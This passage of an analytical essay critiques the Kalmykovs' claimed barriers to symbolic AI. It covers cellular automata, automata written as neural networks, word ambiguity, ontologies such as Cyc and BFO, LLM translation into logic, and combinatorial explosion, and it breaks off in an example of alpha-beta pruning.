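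Opaque mathematics doesn't fit very well as a barrier to symbolic AI. The expert systems of the 1970s ran on if-then rules like the three loan rules, which need no mathematics beyond a percentage. The Kalmykovs call symbolic AI completely transparent, so the opacity of its own methods can hardly have held it back. Much of what they write about opaque mathematics is about neural networks, which they say inherit the problem from continuous mathematics and probability theory.

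A more charitable reading is that symbolic programs lacked a clear way to represent many things acting on each other at once. The lender would need more than three rules to predict how a factory closure would affect borrowers across a town. This may well have been a real gap, but the Kalmykovs give no example of a symbolic AI project that failed because of it.

The preprint appeared in *Information Fusion* in 2025 as *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, according to PeerJ's *Citation sources*, a list of works that cite the 2015 paper. Publication suggests that referees have read the argument, but we don't know what they thought of the list of barriers.

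Independent tests are harder to find. Several of the other papers on PeerJ's list are by the Kalmykovs. Others have titles about batteries, corrosion and management, and no title mentions a test of the grass model. Titles are weak evidence of what a paper contains, however, and a critic of the four barriers might have no reason to cite a paper about grass. It is therefore unclear whether anyone else has tested the proposal or responded to it.

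### The proposed remedy

The Kalmykovs offer the same remedy for all four barriers, a cellular automaton whose rules come from a general theory of the subject. The automaton is the important part for opaque mathematics. At each step, every cell applies if-then rules to itself and its neighbours, and these local conclusions together make up the next state of the whole grid. An observer can stop the automaton at any step and find out why any cell is in its present state.

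They started from an existing program for the Game of Life, an automaton invented by the mathematician John Conway, and replaced its rules with their own theory of an ecosystem. They say they have used the resulting models to show, among other things, how species that need exactly the same resources can coexist indefinitely under conditions where ecologists had thought this impossible.

Kalmykov and Kalmykov describe the general idea as a hypothesis in *Manifesto for transparent mathematical modeling*, and the preprint concludes that its analysis "fully confirmed" it. But the analysis consists of arguments and examples from ecology, and a successful model of competing grasses doesn't show that the same method would work for driving or medicine.

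The remedy works in the grass model, where the automaton tracks every local interaction, but other methods can do this too. Weather forecasters, for example, divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how the air in each affects the air next to it, using continuous quantities such as temperature and pressure. Verhulst's equation doesn't track individual plants because it describes them all with a single number, but a separate equation for each plant, with terms for its neighbours, could.

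### Local rules without a shortcut

Even if an automaton shows every interaction, it may be impossible to tell from the rules what the whole system will do. The Game of Life is the standard example. Each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of them are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Here is what happens to a short row of live cells on an empty grid:

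- A row of three switches between horizontal and vertical forever.
- A row of four turns into a stable ring of six cells after two steps.
- A row of five becomes four separate rows of three after six steps, and these then keep switching.
- A row of six breaks in two and dies out completely at step 12.

Anyone can check these results on squared paper, and the reason for each change is obvious. But the first three cases don't suggest that the fourth row will vanish. Another pattern of five cells, called the R-pentomino, takes 1,103 steps to settle.

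The grass model has a formula that gives step 1,000 directly. Mathematicians have shown that no such general method can exist for the Game of Life. Gilpin (2018) notes in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* that the game is Turing-universal. This means that, given enough space, patterns of live cells can carry out any computation a computer can. A method that predicted the fate of every pattern could therefore predict whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

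Even simpler rules have this property. In Rule 110, the cells form a single row, and the next state of each cell depends only on itself and the cells to its left and right. The cell is off at the next step if all three are on, if all three are off, or if only the left one is on. In the other five cases it is on. Starting from a single live cell, the rows run

1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001

and so on, growing to the left. Eight yes-or-no answers define the whole rule, yet the mathematician Matthew Cook proved that it is Turing-universal too.

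These results rule out a method that works for every pattern, but shortcuts can still exist for particular patterns, such as the row of three. People can also run the automaton to see what happens, though running it may be impractical when they need to know how the system will behave from every possible starting position.

Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, tested whether small transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, could learn to jump ahead. Each was given ten successive rows from an automaton whose rule was not in its training data, and had to predict a later row. The networks got 96% of the cells right in the next row, 80% when they had to skip one row, and less than 75% when they had to skip two or three. When they were also given the rule, they were almost perfect at predicting the next row and at skipping one, but still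 got only about 75% when they had to skip two or three.

Deeper networks could predict further ahead. When Burtsev trained networks to predict several rows at once, they needed two layers to predict one step ahead, four for two steps, seven for three and ten for four. The networks seem to have worked through the steps one after another instead of finding a shortcut. Burtsev tested one type of network on a limited range of rules, so a different design might do better, but Turing's proof applies to every design.

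The Kalmykovs could reply that people can still understand an unpredictable automaton. They define understanding as the ability to reproduce a decision process logically in the imagination, in text or in a computer, starting from the basic elements and their local connections. Under this definition, running the Game of Life counts as understanding it. But running a language model with downloadable weights might then count as understanding it too, since anyone with enough hardware can reproduce its calculations from its basic units and their connections. To exclude the language model, the Kalmykovs have to add that its units don't stand for explicit concepts.

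### The grass model as a neural network

Gilpin proved that any cellular automaton can be written as a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, with exactly the same behaviour. Such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position, just as an automaton applies the same rule to every cell. In his version of the Game of Life, the first layer reads each cell's state and counts its live neighbours, and the later layers determine whether the cell lives.

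The grass model needs even less. Let $L$ be 1 if a cell holds a living plant and 0 if it doesn't, and let $n$ be the number of living plants among its six neighbours. Two hidden units are enough:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; n - 7L)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\; n - 7L - 1)$$

$$L_{\text{next}} = h_1 - h_2$$

If the cell is alive now, subtracting 7 outweighs all six neighbours, so both units are zero and the plant dies. If the cell isn't alive and has no living neighbours, both units are zero and it stays empty. With one living neighbour the result is 1 − 0, and with six it is 6 − 5, so a plant grows in either case. A cell that was alive at the last step and isn't alive now is regenerating, so the network doesn't need a separate unit for regeneration.

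These are the same operations as in the loan network. If the grass model is a white box, then so is this network, because it makes the same predictions and is just as easy to follow. Whether a model is written as an automaton or a neural network therefore doesn't determine whether it is transparent.

The names of the states matter more than the form. The Kalmykovs took the axioms for their grass model from a 1946 paper by Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth on impulses in heart muscle, in which the tissue is at rest, excited or recovering. They point out that a longer recovery period would turn the model into a model of a grass fire. They consider it a strength that the model applies to more than one subject, but nobody could tell from the automaton alone whether it represents a lawn or a heart. A separate theory connects its states to the world, and a modeller could attach the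 same theory to the two hidden units.

Training usually makes a network hard to read. Gilpin trained networks on 2,560 randomly sampled automata, using images of each grid before and after one step. Each network had twelve hidden layers of 100 units, with more than 110,000 weights. All of them learned their rules perfectly, but Gilpin cautions that this does not show generalisation, because they had seen all 512 possible neighbourhoods in training. A network trained on the Game of Life therefore gives the same answers as the game's two-sentence definition, but the rule is spread over thousands of numbers.

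A network that can represent a rule may still fail to learn it. *Generalization over different cellular automata rules learned by a deep feed-forward neural network* (2021) describes an experiment with networks of about the minimum size for the task. They learned to predict one or two steps ahead only with two to ten times the minimum number of parameters, and they failed completely at three to five steps.

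Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, set a harder task. Their networks received eight frames of an automaton on an 8 by 8 grid and had to predict the next eight, with all 512 cells correct. A standard convolutional network did this every time for the Game of Life, which it had been trained on. With rules it had never seen, it predicted 96.3% of the cells correctly but only 18.9% of the full sequences. Even with 99.9% of cells correct, about two sequences in five would contain an error if errors were independent.

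These failures count in favour of the Kalmykovs' approach, because someone who already knows the rule can write it down and get every cell right. But Guo and Liu also found a fix that didn't require anyone to supply the rule. They built a smaller convolutional network that processes two successive frames together, so it can connect each situation with what followed. It completed 99.7% of the sequences. Guo and Liu could design it because they knew that an automaton's next state depends only on nearby cells in the previous frame. The Kalmykovs would expect such theoretical knowledge to help, but Guo and Liu used it to design a neural network.

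## The second and third barriers, word meanings and a general ontology

In the grass model, the rules for living cells define "living" completely, so nobody can misread it. Most words have no such rules. The second barrier Kalmykov and Kalmykov list is that the terms of ordinary language are partly implicit, loose and ambiguous. A program that uses them can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

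### A valid argument with a false conclusion

Suppose the lender copies one rule from a form on which people declare what they have received, and another from a guide to household budgets:

1. A person's income is all the money she receives in a year.
2. A person can afford yearly repayments of up to 30% of her income.

A widow earns £20,000 a year and has just received £90,000 from her husband's life insurance. By rule 1, her income is £110,000. By rule 2, she can afford repayments of £33,000 a year, which is more than she earns.

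The reasoning is valid, because the conclusion must be true if both rules are true. Each rule makes sense in its original document. But in rule 1 "income" means the money that arrives in one particular year, and in rule 2 it means money that keeps arriving. No single meaning makes both rules true. A clerk would probably notice the difference, but the program has one symbol, INCOME, and applies both rules to it.

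The lender can fix this by using two symbols, RECEIVED and REGULAR_INCOME. Rule 2 then applies only to REGULAR_INCOME, and the widow's limit drops to £6,000. The Kalmykovs say that terms can become explicit only within a general theory of their subject, but here the lender only needs someone to notice that the word has two meanings, which doesn't require a theory of economics.

Looseness is harder to fix neatly. It isn't obvious whether a payment that arrives an hour late counts as missed. The lender can set a limit of 24 hours, but the program will then treat people who pay 23 and 25 hours late quite differently, which may not be what anyone wanted. Implicit conditions are harder still, because they don't appear in the text. Under the loan rules, the lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment. The lender presumably didn't mean to refuse people whose bank's computers had failed that day,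 but the rules contain no exception for them.

### The background that rules leave out

The lender could add an exception for bank failures. But a failure that lasted an hour may not excuse a payment that was a week late, so the exception needs a rule about when it applies, and that rule will have exceptions too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that nobody can finish writing such rules. He thought people avoid the regress because they don't start from rules. They have bodies, needs and years of practice in a shared way of life, so they usually see at once what matters in a situation. Dreyfus regarded this background as a kind of skill, which no list of facts could capture.

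Researchers in symbolic AI developed default reasoning, which partly addresses this problem. A default rule holds unless the program has evidence of an exception. If the program is told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies, but it withdraws that conclusion if it is later told that Tweety is a penguin. The programmer no longer has to rule out every exception before the program can draw a conclusion. But someone still has to tell the program which facts are relevant to whether Tweety flies, such as its being a penguin, and which are not, such as its name.

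Many tasks, such as checking a drug dose against a maximum, need very little background. This fits the success of rule-based programs in narrow fields, but it does not affect Dreyfus's argument about everyday life.

Language models have picked up much everyday background from text without having bodies, which counts against Dreyfus's emphasis on bodily skill. They don't refute his claim about rules, though, since nobody wrote this background down explicitly and it is spread over the models' weights. The Kalmykovs cite Dreyfus as an authority for both the second and third barriers, but their remedy is to write explicit axioms, the kind of project he thought would fail.

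### How a symbol gets its meaning

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, raised a different problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so the learner can look up entries forever without finding out what any character refers to. Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in the same position.

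Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give a small demonstration. First-order logic is a standard formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. In it, "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B" becomes

$$\text{Cube}(A) \land \text{Tet}(B) \land \text{LeftOf}(A, B)$$

If someone renames all the symbols, the result is

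$$P_1(c_1) \land P_2(c_2) \land R(c_1, c_2)$$

The two formulas are logically identical. The word "Cube" is a hint to human readers and makes no difference to what a program can deduce.

Adding axioms narrows down the possible meanings. For example, if an axiom is that nothing has both $P_1$ and $P_2$, the symbols can't mean "is red" and "is heavy", because some things are both, but they could still mean "is a room" and "is a corridor". However many axioms one adds, one can always swap the objects consistently and keep every axiom true. Axioms alone therefore can't determine which things in the world the symbols refer to.

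Harnad proposed connecting the simplest symbols to the senses. A neural network could learn to recognise horses and stripes, and the system could then define a zebra as a horse with stripes. The self-driving car got its symbol PEDESTRIAN in this way, and both approaches have the weakness that an opaque network determines when the symbol applies.

The lender doesn't need to encode what a missed payment is in its program, as long as the people who fill in the form and read the answer know. This approach works for any system that gets its facts from people who share an understanding of the words, but not for a system that has to find out the facts itself.

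### Three inventories of the world

The third barrier is that there is no general ontology, a set of concepts that everyone uses. If there were one, programs written by different people could share conclusions without mistakes like the one about income.

Tom Gruber, whose 1995 paper on ontologies the Kalmykovs cite, defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization, in his sense, is a simplified view of the world that someone wants to represent for some purpose. A general ontology is difficult to build because different purposes call for different simplifications.

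Brunello and colleagues show how much the choice matters with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". They translate it in three ways:

- "Passed" is a relation between a student and an exam. The program can record which exam each student passed.
- "Passed some exam" is a single property of a student. The program cannot record which exam it was.
- Students receive grades in exams, and some grades are sufficient. The program can also compare students' grades.

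All three can be correct. A university that only needs to know who may continue could use the single property, while a prize committee would need the grades.

Top-level ontologies define only the most general categories and leave such details to other ontologies. The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is common in biology and medicine. The Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering (DOLCE) is designed to capture the categories behind ordinary language and common sense. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) combines several earlier ontologies. The three differ even in how they categorize the height of a blade of grass.

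| Ontology | Main division | A blade of grass 5 cm high |
|---|---|---|
| BFO | Things that persist through time, and processes that unfold in it | The blade has a height, which is an entity in its own right. "5 cm" is information about that height |
| DOLCE | Objects, events, qualities and abstract things | The blade has a height, which is an entity in its own right and has a position in an abstract space of lengths |
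| SUMO | Physical things and abstract things | Height is a relation between the blade and an abstract quantity, 5 cm |

If the blade grows to 8 cm, BFO and DOLCE treat this as a change in the same height, and a database can record that height's history. In SUMO, the blade is now related to a different quantity, and there is no separate height that changed. A program that merged two databases because both contained the word "height" could treat a relation as a thing.

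All three ontologies can record how the grass grew, so measuring the grass would not show which one is right. The International Organization for Standardization did not settle on one, and has published both BFO and DOLCE as parts of the same standard.

### One ontology or many

The best practical argument for a shared ontology is arithmetic. If 20 organisations each have their own ontology and want to exchange data, they need a translation for every pair:

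$$\frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

With a shared ontology, 20 organisations need only 20 translations, one for each organisation. This saves work only if every organisation can translate its concepts into the shared ones without losing distinctions it needs.

Many useful ontologies are local. Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, collected nine for an experiment. One, from the European Union Agency for Railways, describes tracks and brakes, and another describes products for sale on the web. Their designers did not need general agreement about what a height is. When two local ontologies have to work together, people can often link just the terms they need. The lender, for example, could connect its two meanings of "income" with one rule that excludes one-off payments.

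This counts against the Kalmykovs' claim that the lack of a general ontology is enough to keep symbolic AI from wide use. The claim is more plausible for a general-purpose assistant, which might be asked about a mortgage, a recipe and a sick dog within an hour. Nobody could list in advance all the links it would need.

### Forty years of Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers knowledge this broad by writing down the common sense that people share and rarely mention. *Natural Language Processing* (2012) quotes one of its facts: "Once people die, they stop buying things." Lenat hoped that programs with this knowledge would no longer fail as soon as they were used outside their special field.

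Cyc divides its knowledge into microtheories instead of putting everything into one consistent theory. Each microtheory is a set of statements that agree with each other and belong in the same context. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) describes another system that uses microtheories. That system can keep two incompatible models of physics in separate microtheories and consult either one without running into a contradiction. A microtheory inherits the statements of more general ones, so the people who maintain the system have to make sure that everything in a general microtheory is true in every context that inherits from it.

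Microtheories could prevent the mistake about the widow by giving "income" one meaning in the context of declarations and another in the context of budgets. Someone would still have to notice that the two rules belong in different contexts. Cyc therefore needs a shared vocabulary at the top as well as local theories underneath, which makes it a compromise between one ontology and many.

*Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) reports that Cyc contains about 1.5 million general concepts and 25 million rules and assertions. According to *Natural Language Processing*, the work had taken 600 person-years after 17 years, an average of about 35 people at a time. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) puts the total after four decades at about 2,000 person-years and \$200 million.

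The staff had to generalise wherever they could. Lenat made his own case for Cyc in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The paper estimates that certain rules about pairs of living things would number about a hundred million for the 10,000 most common types alone. With 10,000 species, a single rule that nothing belongs to two species replaces almost 50 million separate statements like "no turtle is a dog".

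Companies and governments have paid for versions of Cyc that cover particular fields. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to help researchers find suitable patients for medical studies. Lenat's main argument for Cyc was that people can check its reasoning. For each conclusion, it produces a complete trace of the arguments for and against, with the origin of every fact and rule.

*Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), from DARPA, calls Cyc impressive but concludes that it has not become a generally useful common-sense service, partly because questions in ordinary language "never quite match the precise symbolic concepts in Cyc". *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) goes further and finds that this line of research has produced no robust system with general common sense. Cyc had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules by 2019, so these critics saw it as more than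 a store of facts, but they thought it still lacked something essential.

Lenat and his critics could both be right. A trace can show that a conclusion follows from Cyc's assertions, but this doesn't help someone whose question Cyc has failed to interpret. Even after three decades of work, outsiders also had too little evidence to measure how much Cyc could do. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) includes the remark that, if Cyc has solved a significant fraction of common-sense reasoning, "it is critical to know that".

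Cyc had a very broad ontology, yet it did not bring symbolic AI into wide use, so the lack of such an ontology can't be the whole explanation. DARPA's complaint about questions that don't match Cyc's concepts concerns the second barrier, word meanings. A bigger ontology might not solve the problem, because people would still ask questions in their own words.

### Axioms for living systems

The Kalmykovs could answer that Cyc's staff should have derived common sense from a theory instead of writing it down piece by piece. They propose that experts in each subject first "purify" its concepts by replacing the loose words of ordinary language with exact terms. The experts would then write axioms that fix the meaning of every term, as Euclid did for geometry, and a cellular automaton would apply the axioms. A general theory of living systems from 1997 would provide the common framework for all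 subjects.

Their ecological models show that this can work on a small scale. Like the grass model, they define every term by explicit rules, and all individuals in them use the same amount of the same resources. These exact definitions let the Kalmykovs test and reject the hypothesis that competing species must differ by some minimum amount. They also restated the principle that one of two complete competitors must drive out the other, and found that a population can collapse when its habitat takes longer to recover. Someone who doubts these results can question the axioms or rerun the program, and is unlikely to have to argue about what "individual" means.

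But the Kalmykovs chose a subject in which they could define everything themselves. Purifying a concept also changes it. An ecologist can define competition as the use of identical resources by motionless plants and deduce a good deal about competition in that sense, but can't tell from the axioms whether the conclusions hold for a real meadow.

The universal ontology doesn't exist yet. The Kalmykovs claim in the preprint's highlights that the four barriers "have been overcome", but in the final section they present the ontology as part of a future programme. They equate the task with a general form of Hilbert's sixth problem. Hilbert posed that problem, which is to find axioms for physics, in 1900, and nobody has solved it completely. It is also unclear how a theory of living systems would define a contract or a prime number.

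Exact definitions would not be enough to produce a shared ethics, and the Kalmykovs don't supply the universal foundation they call for. Suppose 80 out of 100 applicants from one part of town would repay a loan, and 50 out of 100 from another. A lender that knew exactly who would repay could approve those 130 people and refuse everyone else. This is fair if fairness means approving everyone who would repay, and unfair if it means approving the same share of applicants from each place. Both definitions are precise enough for a program to apply, and people could accept every axiom about lending and still disagree about which to use. An axiom favouring one definition would be an ethical judgement, whereas the theory of living systems describes what organisms do.

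### Language models as translators

Language models offer a different way past both barriers. A developer can have a model translate people's ordinary wording into logic, instead of asking them to remove the ambiguity themselves, or have it build the ontology. Researchers tested both ideas in 2025 and 2026.

*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) separates choosing a vocabulary from translating into it, and tests only the translation. Each of four models received an English sentence and a list of symbols with their meanings, and had to write a formula in first-order logic. A program then checked whether the formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. The sentences came from logic exercises and from FOLIO, a collection of short stories for testing logical reasoning.

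The results depend on the reference formulas, and many of those were wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked 275 examples from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, which GPT-4 had generated. They found errors in the reference formulas for 42.5% of the FOLIO examples and 42% of the MALLS examples. They also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO examples and 51% of the MALLS examples to be ambiguous, meaning that more than one translation was defensible even with a fixed vocabulary. The reviewers at first disagreed about whether an example was ambiguous in about one case in ten. Correcting the references raised the score of the best model, Gemma 4 31B, from 51% to 74% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS.

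Longer texts are harder to formalise. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested whether models could formalise a whole textbook. When the models worked as agents, they produced more formulas that the computer accepted as grammatical, but they did not produce more formulas with the right meaning.

In *CQ4OE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to build ontologies that could answer a given set of questions, such as "Which plants eat animals?" For this question, a model has to add the concept of carnivorous plants, which the question doesn't name, and state that they are plants and eat some animals. Bakker and colleagues gave twelve models the classes and properties of an existing ontology and asked which axioms connected them.

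Both studies report F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones.

| Task | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a sentence with the vocabulary supplied | Brunello and colleagues (2025) | 72% to 94% of formulas match, depending on the model and the sentences |
| The same, with corrected references and only unambiguous examples | Brunello and colleagues (2026) | 83% and 94% for the best model |
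| Formalise a logic textbook | *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization* | Below 26% for every model, with three attempts at each item |
| Build an ontology from questions | Li and colleagues | Average F1 of 60% for classes, 32% for properties and 17% for the hierarchy |
| Supply every axiom a question needs | Li and colleagues | 2% of questions |
| Find the axioms of an existing ontology | Bakker and colleagues | Average F1 of 36% for subclasses and 3% to 11% for other types |

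Models are therefore much better at translating into a vocabulary than at designing one. The low scores for ontologies are partly unfair, because both studies compare the models' work with one human design, and another design might be just as good. But some of the omissions would matter under any design. In the ontology for water systems, the models missed the chain from water meter to meter to sensor to device, so a program that used their ontology could not work out that a water meter is a device.

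Several of the models in the table were small or already old when the studies appeared, so more capable models may do better. Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza (2026), in *When Does Bigger Help?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on parts of the task. They concluded that size alone is a poor guide to quality, and that relations other than "is a kind of" remain difficult for models of every size. Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *OntoLearner*, attribute the difficulty more to a mismatch between how models encode knowledge and how ontologies organise it than to a lack of capability. If they are right, general progress in AI may help less with this task than one would expect.

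Other published success rates are higher, but some of them come from tests in which a language model marks the answers. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reproduced a published score of 97% for translating mathematics problems into formal statements. To mark each translation, one model translates the formal statement back into English and another compares the result with the original problem, but nobody had first established how accurate this check was. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) had people check similar translations and found that the published accuracies were largely inflated.

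### Where the ambiguity goes

A translator can get round part of the second barrier. It lets people write rules in ordinary English, and a program can then check the consequences with complete rigour. *Position* (2026) argues that translation followed by a reliable symbolic checker extends symbolic methods to subjects they could not cover before. This seems right, and a translator could have helped Cyc interpret questions.

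But the checker starts from whatever formula it receives. If a model translates the rules about the widow using one symbol for both kinds of income, the checker will correctly prove from that translation that she can afford £33,000 a year. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns about this kind of failure, in which a translator silently picks one of several readings and the proof succeeds for the wrong specification.

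Its remedy is to translate each requirement several times and have a solver check whether the versions are equivalent. If they keep differing, the sentence is probably ambiguous, and the solver can produce a case on which they differ, which for the lender might be a widow with an insurance payment. A person can then pick the intended version. The method will miss an ambiguity if every translation reflects the same interpretation, which is quite likely when they all come from one model.

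Even an accurate translation system can be limited by missing concepts. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates English into a logic for sequences of events. Its developers removed 48% of the existing test data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, and the system then scored 96% and 100% on the two strictest sets that remained. On driving laws, the main limitation was a gap in the vocabulary, a small-scale example of the third barrier.

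So language models have lowered the second barrier considerably and the third one much less, and they have moved some of the ambiguity into an opaque translator. How much this matters depends on when the translator is used. If it translates the lender's policy once, people can read the resulting rules and correct them before anyone applies for a loan. They would need to, because even if each sentence has a 94% chance of being translated correctly and the errors are independent, a policy of 20 sentences has only a 29% chance of being entirely correct. After that, every decision follows from rules that people have checked. If the model also has to translate each applicant's letter into facts, it can make a new mistake with every letter, and nobody will have read the resulting formula before the program decides.

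## The fourth barrier, combinatorial explosion

Even if people have read and corrected every rule in a program, it still has to work out what follows from the rules, or which of many options best meets a goal. The Kalmykovs' last barrier is that a program may never finish if it tries every option.

### Counting the possibilities

If a program has $b$ choices at each of $d$ steps, it faces

$$b \times b \times \dots \times b = b^d$$

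different sequences of choices. Suppose the lender has 60 suitable applicants but can't afford to lend to all of them, and wants the group of loans that earns the most interest within a fixed budget. Each applicant is a yes-or-no choice, so there are $2^{60}$ possible groups, or about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$. A computer that checked a billion groups a second would need about 37 years. With 100 applicants it would need about $4 \times 10^{13}$ years, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. Faster hardware hardly helps. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more applicants in the same time, because ten more yes-or-no choices multiply the number of groups by 1,024.

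But the lender doesn't have to check every group. Suppose all the loans are in whole thousands of pounds and the budget is £1 million. A program can consider the applicants one at a time and record in a table the most interest the lender could earn from the applicants so far, for every budget from £0 to £1 million in steps of £1,000. For each new applicant and budget, it compares the best result without her to her interest plus the recorded best for the money left after her loan. With 100 applicants, the table has about 100,000 entries, and an ordinary computer can fill it in under a second. The method works because lending to one applicant affects the others only by reducing the money left for them.

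A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard, and some symbolic programs barely search. An expert system whose if-then rules each have one definite conclusion can draw all its conclusions about one applicant by using each rule at most once, even if it has thousands of rules. Combinatorial explosion was therefore a much bigger obstacle to planning, game playing and general theorem proving than to expert systems of this kind.

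### Lighthill's verdict

The Kalmykovs trace this barrier to James Lighthill's survey for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) offered only a lay person's view of the field after two months of reading and discussion. Lighthill judged much of the field a failure. According to *Lighthill report*, an online encyclopaedia entry, he found robots with hand-eye coordination and common sense entirely disappointing, and chess programs no better than human amateurs. He blamed combinatorial explosion. General methods quickly became too slow as problems grew, and programs needed detailed heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try) for each kind of problem. He expected researchers to abandon this part of AI within 25 years, while practical automation and computer models of the brain would join other fields.

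John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, criticised Lighthill in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that Lighthill was a famous hydrodynamicist who claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. He also replied that AI researchers had recognised combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that Lighthill had left out their subject, the study of problem solving in its own right.

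The Council printed the survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with comments by four other scientists. One of them, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, thought the best reason to pursue AI was what it could teach people about the human mind, and suggested the name "cognitive science".

McCarthy was right that the problem was already known, but this didn't answer Lighthill's complaint that nobody had solved it. Lighthill also accepted that programs could do better with knowledge of a particular problem, which was part of a solution. The Kalmykovs cite him for the barrier but don't discuss how far such knowledge has since reduced it.

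### What NP-completeness adds

Two years before Lighthill's report, Stephen Cook had stated the difficulty more precisely. An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial algorithm can check.

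Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem in NP. The input is a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some assignment of values makes the formula true. Anyone who has such an assignment can check it quickly, but finding one may take a long search. Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means a program can rewrite any problem in NP as a satisfiability problem in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

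NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the cases people care about are hard. The lender's problem is itself NP-complete when the question is whether any group of loans within the budget can earn at least a given amount. The table solves it quickly only because the budget is a small number of thousands. The table would be impossibly long if the budget had 30 digits and every digit mattered, but lenders don't have budgets like that.

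NP-completeness also does not show that a program must try all $2^n$ assignments of $n$ variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about 3SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition mentions at most three variables. The hypothesis, which hundreds of papers relied on, is that for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm can solve 3SAT in time $2^{\varepsilon n}$.

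The hypothesis now appears to be false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026, both of them the work of AI models, which solve 3SAT in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The factor that multiplies $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed $\varepsilon$. But it shrinks extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the factor would be 1.06 for 100 variables, which is no saving, and still 0.13 for $2^{10{,}000}$ variables.

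The real constants are much worse. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that an improved version of the algorithm would overtake the best older methods at about $2^{8{,}600{,}000{,}000}$ variables. The observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms, so nobody could write such a formula down. Majdoddin had help from Anthropic's models, and others may correct the figure, but it could be wrong by an enormous factor and the algorithm would still be impractical.

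Some sources do not treat the refutation as settled. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two papers "claim to refute" the hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a computer has checked OpenAI's proof for a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis, and that Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which no algorithm can solve satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the newer hypothesis still hold with slightly weaker exponents, so the worst case remains almost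 as bad as before.

### Searching less

Practical programs cope with the explosion mainly by ruling out many possibilities at once. Suppose a route planner has found a 12-kilometre route and is now considering a different one, which has covered 7 kilometres and is still 6 kilometres from the destination in a straight line. Any route that continues from there must be at least 13 kilometres long, so the planner can discard them all without examining each one. Straight-line distance is a safe heuristic because it never overestimates the remaining distance. A cruder heuristic, such as always taking the road that points towards the destination, is faster but may miss the best route.

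Similar reasoning settled which round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden is the shortest. The number of possible tours has about 99,000 digits. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597 in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so Helsgaun's was within 0.01% of the best, which would have been good enough for most purposes. In May 2004 they proved that his tour was the shortest. The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one of the computers they used.

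In a game, the program also has to allow for an opponent. Alpha-beta pruning rules out moves that a sensible player would avoid. Suppose White can play A or B, and higher scores are better for White:

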